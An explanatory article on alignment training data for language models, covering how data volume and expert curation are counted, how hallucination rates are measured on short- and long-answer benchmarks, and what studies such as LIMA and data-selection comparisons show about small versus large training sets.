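# Expert-curated data, data volume and hallucination in the alignment training of language models

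## What "expert-curated data" and "data volume" mean in alignment training

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through a second, much smaller round of training, called alignment training or post-training, using example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. These assistants still hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent statements that are false or that are not supported by a document they were given. A common claim is that a small amount of alignment data from experts reduces hallucination more than a large amount of ordinary data does.

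Human data is slow and expensive to get. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, writes that a fairly small contract for human judgements costs about $500,000. A typical contract delivers its data in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. The alternative is to generate the data with existing models, which yields millions of examples without a vendor.

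The claim is hard to judge because it doesn't distinguish between who wrote the data, whether the data is correct, how much of it there is, and whether the model already knows the facts in it. A dataset can have any of these properties without the others.

### The stages of training and what goes into them

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from an enormous body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for their open models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The Korean company SKT used about 8.2 trillion, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and NVIDIA used a corpus of 25 trillion for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Much of this text is now machine-generated. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports pre-training a 375-billion-parameter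 model on 15.1 trillion tokens and generating roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the whole model family.

This stage produces the base model. Pre-training supplies most of what a model knows, as the K2 Team also notes, and uses far more data than alignment. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the 5.93 trillion used in the first stage of pre-training. The boundary between pre-training and alignment has become less sharp, however. Both SKT and the Olmo team mix instruction-style examples into the later part of base-model training, so a base model in 2026 has often seen questions with answers before alignment training begins.

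Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. The developer takes a prompt *x* with an example answer *y* and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable, one token at a time. Training minimizes

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth. If the example answer contains a wrong date, training makes the wrong date more probable, exactly as it would the right one.

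People wrote most of the SFT answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that was the template for ChatGPT, but models now write most SFT answers. The Olmo team generated answers with two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The K2 Team generated its data mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. It first trained on all of this data without filtering for correctness, then repeated only the correct part in a final phase. The useful amount of data varies widely. *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book says that SFT can work with 1,000 to 10,000 high-quality samples in one domain and often still shows strong gains at millions of prompts.

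Preference training uses pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. In the older method, a separate reward model learns from the pairs to give any answer a score r(x, y). The assistant then generates answers of its own, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards those that score well. A penalty keeps it near its starting point, so that training maximizes

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

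Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and works on the pairs directly. For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

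Both methods learn from a comparison, so the label gives the model limited information about facts. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just clearer, safer or less wrong than the rejected one, rather than correct in any absolute sense. Sometimes both answers are wrong. Preference pairs can also be made without a judge. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took every chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and every rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, expecting the larger model to usually do better. Open preference sets in current use range from tens of thousands of pairs to hundreds of thousands. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback and 259,922 in Dolci-Instruct-DPO.

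In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The data consists of prompts, each with a way to check the answer. The Olmo team's mathematics checker compares the final result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. Its code checker runs the program against test cases. Open-ended chat has no such test, so another language model grades the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. This stage is not always separate from preference training. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA ran both kinds of reinforcement learning together and sent each sample to a checker or a reward model, depending on the task.

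The table compares four recipes. The figures for InstructGPT and Tülu 3 are Lambert's, and the others come from the developers' own reports.

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | K2-Horizon 375B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 10,000 examples | about 1 million examples | 2.27 million examples | 330 billion tokens |
| Preference training | comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning | about 1 million pairs | 200,000 pairs | no separate stage |
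| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | none | about 10,000 prompts | 104,869 prompts | 5,600, 7,500 and 15,000 prompts in three of five domains |

The order of the stages is no longer fixed either. The K2 Team put its large SFT run after reinforcement learning, to repair weaknesses that testing had exposed. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a wider change in 2026, with several developers now training a separate specialist model for each domain and then combining the specialists into one. DeepSeek did this for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Like the K2 Team, it calls the specialist models "experts", but the experts in "expert-curated data" are people.

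### Counting data

Data volume means the number of training examples or labels, whatever their quality. The number depends heavily on what one counts. The mathematics dataset DAPO contains each prompt 100 times, and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) removed the copies, which left 17,391 prompts. A third of the SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think 7B, some 753,000, come from a single mathematics source that pairs each problem with 16 different solutions, so they cover roughly 47,000 distinct problems.

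Data volume is also harder to measure in reinforcement learning, because the model answers each prompt many times. The K2 Team drew between 8 and 128 attempts per prompt, depending on the domain. With 8 attempts each, 15,000 prompts produce 120,000 scored answers in one pass without adding any questions. A buyer told that one dataset is "ten times larger" than another should therefore ask whether it has ten times as many questions, answers, labels or tokens.

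### Five activities that people call curation

Researchers often classify alignment data by how much of the work a machine does. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) separates human-crafted, semi-automated and fully automated methods, and treats data selection as a further topic. For the claim about experts, it is more useful to ask what the expert does, and there are at least five possibilities.

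An expert may write the answers that a model learns to imitate, as when a tax lawyer replies to a question. Early post-training depended on carefully written human answers, but Lambert reports that human effort now goes largely into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. Expert-written answers are also used for grading. The reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Think includes 7,129 prompts from a collection of college-level questions, and the model's responses are graded against answers that domain experts wrote for examinations. The model is not trained to imitate those answers. The volume of commissioned answers is a matter of budget, since a buyer can order 500 or 50,000 from the same lawyers.

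An expert may instead correct existing answers, often a model's drafts. For example, a pharmacist might change a dose or delete a sentence. This doesn't change the number of examples, so correction can change the data's accuracy without changing its volume.

Selection leaves each example as it was and changes only which ones remain. LIMA, a well-known set of 1,000 examples from 2023, owes its reputation largely to careful selection. But the word "selected" gives little information about who chose the examples or by what standard. Programs now do most of the selection. The Olmo team's filters removed unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition and mentions of other model developers, among other things. The K2 Team passed more than 16 million public examples through an automatic validator, and states that a pass certifies structure and format, not correct content. For its reasoning data, the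 same team discarded problems that the model already solved more than 80 percent of the time, removed those with faulty reference answers, and kept 7,500 of the hardest. A specialist who reads for factual errors applies a different standard from any of these filters, but someone could describe the smaller set that each leaves as curated. Selection can also leave a large set, for example when someone removes 1,000 bad examples from a million.

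Experts can also read two answers and mark which is better, commonly on a five-point scale that developers often reduce to a simple choice between the two. This adds no new text to the data, so if neither answer contains the right date, the expert's preference cannot supply it. The volume of labels can grow without the volume of text growing, for instance when three doctors judge the same pair.

Finally, an expert may write a grading rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet. A language model then grades answers against it. In part of the K2 Team's instruction-following data, a model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the share of criteria on which its verdict matches the expected one. Rubrics need not come from experts, but when they do, a model can use one page of a specialist's work to score thousands of answers. The difference between the amount of expert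 labour and the volume of data is largest here, so a statement such as "we trained on a small amount of expert data" is close to meaningless without a unit.

### Two kinds of hallucination

A factuality hallucination is a statement by the model that contradicts facts about the world. For example, a model produces one if it says the Danube ends in the Baltic Sea, because the river flows into the Black Sea.

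A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the source document given to the model does not support. Suppose a doctor's note records that a patient takes metformin but gives no reason, and the model's summary reads "takes metformin for type 2 diabetes". The added words may well be true, since this is the drug's most common use, but doctors also prescribe it for other conditions. A reader would wrongly think that the note contained a diagnosis.

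A summary can also be faithful but false, if it accurately repeats an error in its source. A careful reader can check faithfulness with the document and enough knowledge to understand it, but to check factuality, a curator must know the answer or find it elsewhere. Researchers also measure the two differently. For example, they commonly estimate factuality with FActScore, the average share of an answer's separate claims that a reference source supports. So "expert data reduced hallucination" could mean that answers became more faithful to their sources or that they became more factually accurate.

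### A correct answer that the model does not know

In an invented training example about an invented town, the prompt is "When did Kelderby open its first public library?" and the answer is "1911". The answer is correct and was written by an expert, a local historian who looked up the opening in the municipal archive.

Suppose a researcher asks the base model the question twenty times before any fine-tuning. The model gives eleven different years, none of them 1911. The pre-training text mentioned the town a few times but never included the date. This fact counts as unknown to the model because the usual test is whether the base model can recall a fact before fine-tuning.

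SFT on this example makes "1911" more probable after the question. The model could learn this by storing the date, or by becoming more likely to give a definite year for any small town it has stored nothing about, including towns that are not in the training data. The historian's care does not determine which of these happens, because the loss is computed only on the tokens of the answer, which don't record how the historian found the date.

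Each property of the example can change without changing the others. A student who copies the date from the town's website produces the same training example with no expert involved. If the historian misreads the archive and writes "1917", the example is wrong but still expert-written and still unknown to the model. Adding a thousand similar questions about other small towns would increase the data volume without changing the other properties. Whether the fact is known also depends on the model. A base model trained on the county's digitized newspapers might recall 1911 every time, in which case the historian's answer would contain nothing new for it.

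This problem may be worse with experts than with ordinary writers, because people hire specialists for knowledge that others lack, and public text often contains little of it. A dataset of specialist answers could then be more accurate than a crowd-written one but also contain more facts that the model cannot recall.

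## How hallucination rates are measured

Researchers measure hallucination in two main ways, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In a short-answer test, each question has a single correct answer, and a grader marks the model's reply as right, wrong or an abstention. In a long-answer test, the researcher splits a reply into single checkable statements, called atomic claims, and counts how many of them a reference source supports.

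### Short answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. For each question, one person wrote the question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched. The writers also had to find questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong. A model's error rate on SimpleQA is therefore a poor estimate of how often it errs in ordinary use.

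A language model grades each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. A reply counts as wrong if any part of it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge. It counts as not attempted if it doesn't give the full answer but contradicts nothing in the reference.

Suppose two models get the same 1,000 questions. For each model, *c* is the number of right answers, *i* the number of wrong answers, *a* the number of abstentions and *N* the total.

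| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | c, i, a | 800, 180, 20 | 300, 350, 350 |
| Accuracy | c / N | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong per question | i / N | 18% | 35% |
| Wrong among attempts | i / (c + i) | 18.4% | 53.8% |
| Wrong among questions not answered correctly | i / (i + a) | 90% | 50% |

Model A does much better on the first two error rates and much worse on the last. It fails to answer only 200 questions correctly, but it guesses on 180 of those. Model B fails to answer 700 correctly but abstains on half of them. A user would still receive 350 false answers from B and only 180 from A. The last rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, which is different from how many false answers its users see.

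*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the last rate, defined as i / (p + i + a), where *p* counts partially correct answers. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. Multiplying each model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly: about 49% for GPT-5, 39% for Grok 4 and 22% for Haiku, which therefore gave more wrong answers than right ones despite its low hallucination rate.

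Two models can have the same rate of wrong answers among attempts but differ greatly in how many questions they get wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were both wrong on 46% of their attempts. But GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Opus 4 only 36%, so GPT-5 was wrong on 44% of all questions and Opus 4 on 16%. GPT-5 also answered more questions correctly, 51% against 19%.

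Several scores try to combine correctness and abstention in one number. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are right, which simplifies to

F = 2c / (N + c + i)

Model A scores 80.8% and model B 36.4%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in this score. One more guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For model B, that threshold is 18.2%.

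An alternative without the loophole gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong one, where *p* is a penalty the tester chooses. With a penalty of 9, a model must get at least 90% of its attempts right to avoid a negative score. AA-Omniscience sets the penalty at 1 and multiplies the average by 100, which gives 62 for model A and −5 for model B. A model that abstained on every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

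The wording of the prompt also matters. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. A program generated the benchmark's original 6,000 questions, which were meant to be answerable only by an expert, from authoritative publications on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. SimpleQA, by contrast, leans towards trivia. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in it about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and removed nearly all of them as duplicates.

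Both benchmarks test what a model can recall without help. Models with access to search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so these rates don't apply to an assistant that can look things up.

### Long answers

Most replies contain many claims, and some can be true while others are false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that a single ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average. Their procedure starts by asking a model for a biography of a person who has a Wikipedia page. They set aside replies in which the model abstains. They then split each remaining reply into atomic claims and check every claim against Wikipedia. For a reply *y*,

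f(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y

FActScore = average of f(y) over the prompts that the model answers

When people checked the claims, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so almost everyone now uses an automatic version in which one language model splits the text into claims, a search program retrieves passages, and a language model decides whether the passages support each claim.

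Biographies are unusually easy to split into facts. Other answers mix facts with advice, opinions and comparisons that nobody could verify. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extract only the verifiable claims and check each against up to ten Google results. Their metric also takes account of how much correct information a reply contains. If a reply has *C* claims, of which *S* have support, then

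precision P = S / C

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where *K* is the number of claims that a full answer should contain. VeriScore is the average of F1@K over all prompts.

A claim that VeriScore counts as unsupported may still be true, because the category includes both claims that search results contradict and claims for which they are inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim. The search results therefore contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims. An expert's training data could teach a model to make true statements about subjects that the web covers poorly, and VeriScore would count many of those statements as unsupported.

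*WildHallucinations*, or WildHalu, extends the method to subjects that people ask chatbots about. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took about 7,900 names of people, places, products and other things from a million real conversations, and collected web pages about each. Just over half had no Wikipedia page, and models made more errors on those. The benchmark has an ordinary score, which works like FActScore and leaves out abstentions, and a strict score. The strict score gives a reply 1 if every claim in it has support, and 0 if any claim lacks support or the model abstains. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest ordinary score, 93.4%, and abstained most often, on 27% of prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led on the strict score.

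The same approach can measure faithfulness if it checks the model's output against the document the model was given instead of Wikipedia or search results. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describe one such metric for summaries, called SummaC. A model estimates how strongly each sentence of the document implies each sentence of the summary. SummaC keeps the highest value for each summary sentence and averages those values. A legal benchmark described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is stricter, because a task scores zero if the work contains any material hallucination.

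### How length and abstention move a score

Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones in all three models that people evaluated. They suggest that models state well-known facts first, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to further ones. A model can therefore raise its FActScore by stopping sooner. The open models Alpaca and Vicuna, which share a base model, had similar scores at the same size, but Vicuna made about 51 claims per biography and Alpaca 17, so Vicuna gave roughly three times as many correct facts and three times as many unsupported ones. Terse training data could affect the score in the same way as training data that improved accuracy.

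F1@K corrects for short answers, but the result depends on *K*. For example, if a short reply has 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and a long one has 40 claims, 28 of them supported, the short reply scores 60% and the long one 82% at K = 20. At K = 10, the short reply scores 90% and the long one still scores 82%. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims across all the tested models, so adding a model that makes many claims to the comparison can change every model's score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of supported claims, but still calls the metric VeriScore.

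Models can also pad an answer with true statements that don't address the prompt. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) removed such statements from the answers of models trained to be more factual. Precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

Researchers disagree about how to score an abstention, and the choice can change which model scores higher. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) counts a refusal as fully supported. One of its models refused 252 of 500 biographies and had a FActScore of 76.4%. The score would be about 52% under the original definition, which leaves out refusals, and 26% if refusals counted as zero. The comparison model, trained on the unmodified data, refused only four times and scored about 34% under all three methods. Precision did improve, by about 18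 points when refusals are left out and 42 when they count as fully supported, but counting them as zero turns the gain into a loss of about 8 points. The paper also reports that the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims per answer next to every FActScore. Without these figures, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored higher because its answers were better, because they were shorter, or because it answered fewer questions.

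### How well automatic judges agree with people

On short answers, automatic graders almost always agree with people. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA replies and disagreed with two of the grades. Graders make more mistakes on difficult cases. When a person answered 1,000 of the questions as a check, the grader marked 56 answers wrong, but 15 of those were right. The check also showed that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for example because reputable sources gave different dates.

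Haas and colleagues looked for replies that the grader marked inconsistently by having it grade each reply ten times, then reading those with the most disagreement. Many were approximate numbers. The original grader marked a reply of 8,333 United Nations volunteers wrong because the reference answer was 8,282, so the revised version accepts a range. Others were vague refusals or statements that the information did not exist. These replies matter most for the AA-Omniscience rate, which depends on whether a reply is graded as a wrong answer or an abstention.

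Long answers are harder to judge, and people do not always agree about them. In the FActScore study, two annotators gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of claims, depending on the model. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Song and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.73 among three people checking claims against search results, and three experts labelling claims for *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) reached 0.62. The quality of human labels also varies. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate long texts, found that only 22% of papers described any procedure for ensuring annotation quality.

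For each model, the best automatic version of FActScore came within two percentage points of the score from human labels. But no single version was best for all three models, and a poorly chosen one scored ChatGPT at 75.4%, compared with 58.3% from human labels. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, used as a judge, was more accurate on single claims than a smaller Llama-based judge, but often gave a less accurate overall score because most of its errors were in accepting unsupported claims. The Llama judge made more errors, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out. A judge that scores a model accurately may therefore still make too many errors on single claims to decide which training examples are correct.

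Gharsallah and colleagues tested judges by having a language model add more and more false details to correct answers in four steps, for example by changing a date and then a country. A good metric's score should fall at each step. Methods that split the answer into claims and compared them with the reference tracked the decline better than a single language model judging the whole answer. In earlier work that they review, language-model judges missed the damage from planted errors in more than half of cases on average. Those judges date from the GPT-4o period or earlier, so the results may understate what current judges can do.

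Measuring coverage requires a separate check, because a judge must identify what an answer leaves out. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025), an automatic judge agreed with people 81.3% of the time on whether a comprehensiveness metric's output was correct.

Amatya and colleagues applied five published methods for improving factuality to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that changing the evidence source, the value of *K* or the judge moved the scores more than any of the methods did. A gain of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one model is more factual than another, unless the same judge scored both with the same evidence and settings.

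### Current rates of leading models

Artificial Analysis now runs version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. It also changed the grader from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores from 2025 are not comparable with scores from version 1.1.

As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on accuracy, with 79%, and on the net score of right minus wrong answers, with 67. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. A small model can achieve a low rate by abstaining whenever it is unsure, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

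Fable's hallucination rate is much higher than its accuracy might suggest. An accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 imply that it was wrong on about 12% of all questions, or roughly 57% of those it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. But its net score is at most 64, the third-place score, so it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. Users might prefer Fable if they can check the answers and Gemini if they can't.

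None of these differences can be attributed to the models' alignment data, because the models differ in size, pre-training text, how their developers trained them to abstain and how long they reason before answering. Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, 65 or 64 depending on its effort setting, even though its training data is the same. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that FActScore ranged from 17% to around 40% among open models with about 7 billion parameters, but they could only list the base model, the data and the training recipe as possible causes.

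## Small curated instruction sets compared with large ones

The case for small, carefully chosen training sets rests mainly on two projects from 2023, LIMA and Meta's Llama 2. Neither project tested whether a small set led to fewer hallucinations than a large one. Later researchers tested how data volume affects factual accuracy, and in the most direct comparison, a set about 270 times larger made little difference.

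### The case from 2023

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves.

Zhou and colleagues selected examples mainly for popularity, variety and style. On Stack Exchange, they looked for the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. A program then removed answers that were under 1,200 characters, over 4,096 characters, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. In the answers they wrote themselves, they aimed for a uniform tone. Votes on Stack Exchange may well favour correct answers, but they describe no fact-checking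 by specialists.

The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is the project's explanation for why so few examples could be enough. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with users. One experiment supports this well. LIMA's 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 example conversations and trained again, it failed on 1 of 46.

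The hypothesis doesn't imply that a small set reduces hallucination. If fine-tuning teaches a style, that style might include answering every question confidently and in detail, whether or not the model has learned the facts. A thousand examples could teach this as easily as they teach the format of a conversation.

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA by showing crowd workers its responses to 300 prompts next to those of other assistants. The workers rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model trained on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements. None of these figures measures how often LIMA hallucinates, and the crowd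 workers may not have checked the claims in the responses they compared.

LIMA's comparison with Alpaca changes the source and style of the data along with its volume. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran separate tests on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, and asked ChatGPT to grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples gave a score about half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Making the filtered set up to 16 times larger gave no further improvement. This is good evidence that more of the same data did not make answers more helpful, at least as ChatGPT judged them. But the filters removed answers for their style as well as their quality, so the half-point gain can't be attributed to correctness.

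Meta's developers reached a similar view while building a commercial-scale assistant. In *Llama 2* (2023), they report setting aside millions of third-party examples, many of which they found too uniform or too poor in quality, and using fewer but better examples from their own vendors. They stopped collecting these after 27,540. They write that results "notably improved", but don't give figures or say whether the model hallucinated less. The vendors' annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers, and the paper doesn't describe them as experts in the subjects they wrote about.

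The Llama 2 team also compared 180 of the human-written answers with the model's own output and found the model's answers often just as good. It concluded that annotators' time would be better spent judging answers than writing them, and then collected more than 1.4 million preference comparisons. Its reward models were still becoming more accurate with more comparisons when collection ended. Llama 2 therefore combined a small SFT set with a very large preference set, which makes it a poor example of alignment with little data.

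### Good style and wrong answers

Human and AI judges can prefer a less accurate model. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the LIMA model gave many incorrect answers. GPT-4o, using the LIMA project's judging prompt, still preferred its responses more often than those of the model trained on mathematics.

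In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with much larger datasets. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of its output, most of it from conversations users shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

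With more training data, the imitation models came closer to ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But training on the broad conversation data lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model. In one answer about machine learning methods, the imitation model reproduced ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

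Some of the fall may come from the scoring. Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the reference, and a model trained on conversations may phrase a correct answer differently. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational data conflicts with the benchmark's format. The score also doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so it isn't a hallucination rate.

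The researchers raised the same score with a much smaller set of about 6,000 short questions and answers, which they had ChatGPT generate in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these took the smaller model to 22% and the larger one to 27%, close to ChatGPT's own 31%. The small set did better because it resembled the test. The result doesn't show that quality matters more than quantity, since ChatGPT wrote the answers in both datasets.

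Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without subject knowledge or a lot of time easily miss errors in confident, well-organized answers. They recommended using domain experts as evaluators, which is separate from using experts to create training data. Their conclusion means that the 2023 preference results can't show whether small sets make models more truthful.

### Chosen subsets compared with random ones

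After LIMA, many researchers built programs to pick a small, high-quality subset from a large dataset. If a model trained on such a subset performs as well as one trained on the full dataset, the selection may have been good, or any subset of that size may have been enough. Researchers can find out by training another model on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) made this comparison in more than 60 configurations. They used four methods to select subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four datasets. One method uses GPT-3.5 to score each example, and another takes the longest answers. A third, Cherry, keeps examples that are difficult for a partly trained model. The fourth, DEITA, combines quality scores with a check that each new example isn't too similar to those already chosen.

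No method beat random selection consistently. DEITA came closest, winning in every configuration on AlpacaEval, but it did not keep this advantage on other tests. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better. Results also changed with subset size. On Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, Cherry was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000.

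Selection can also cost more than it saves. For the 52,000-example Alpaca dataset, Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost of renting computers at about $111 for Cherry and $34 for DEITA, compared with $16 for training on the whole dataset. The selection methods still had some value, since models trained on random subsets of the examples that no method had chosen usually did worse than all the others.

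Larger pools gave similar results. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selection methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method selected 10,000 examples to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. No method was significantly better than five random subsets of the same size across the tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following.

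Some methods failed because their score measured something other than quality. One of them, IFD, divides the model's loss on an answer given the question by its loss on the answer alone. A high ratio is supposed to indicate a difficult and therefore useful example. On OpenHermes, however, IFD mostly picked very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens. Methods that also selected for variety generally did better. When Xia and colleagues first grouped the examples by topic and then took the highest-scoring ones from each group, another method's results improved by about five points for Llama 3 and three for Qwen2.

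The full datasets beat every subset in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, so volume helped. For Llama 3 on OpenHermes, the average score was 57.2 with all the data and between 51.6 and 54.0 with the random subsets. Most of that difference came from school mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, every fine-tuned model scored lower than its base model, whether it was trained on the full dataset, a random subset or a selected one. MMLU doesn't measure how often a model makes false statements when it writes its own answers, but these results don't suggest that either selection or volume added factual knowledge.

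*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind, which compared methods for selecting 10,000 to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Several methods did worse when selecting from this pool than when selecting the same number of examples from a pool of 200,000. Only one method, RDS+, beat random selection on average in every setting.

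RDS+ looks for training examples that resemble the tasks the developer cares about. The developer first supplies a set of query examples, usually tens to hundreds from each task. The model reads every query and every candidate in the pool, and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. RDS+ takes the hidden states from the model's last layer and combines them into one weighted average for the whole example:

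h(d) = Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i and wᵢ is a weight that depends on the token's position. The similarity between a query *v* and a candidate *d* is the cosine of the angle between their averages:

score(v, d) = cos( h(v), h(d) )

The method then cycles through the queries, adding the remaining candidate most similar to each one, until the set is full. This keeps examples similar to just a few queries from filling the whole set. If there are several tasks, the method cycles through the tasks instead, adding the remaining candidate with the highest score for each. A candidate's score for a task is its highest similarity to any of that task's queries.

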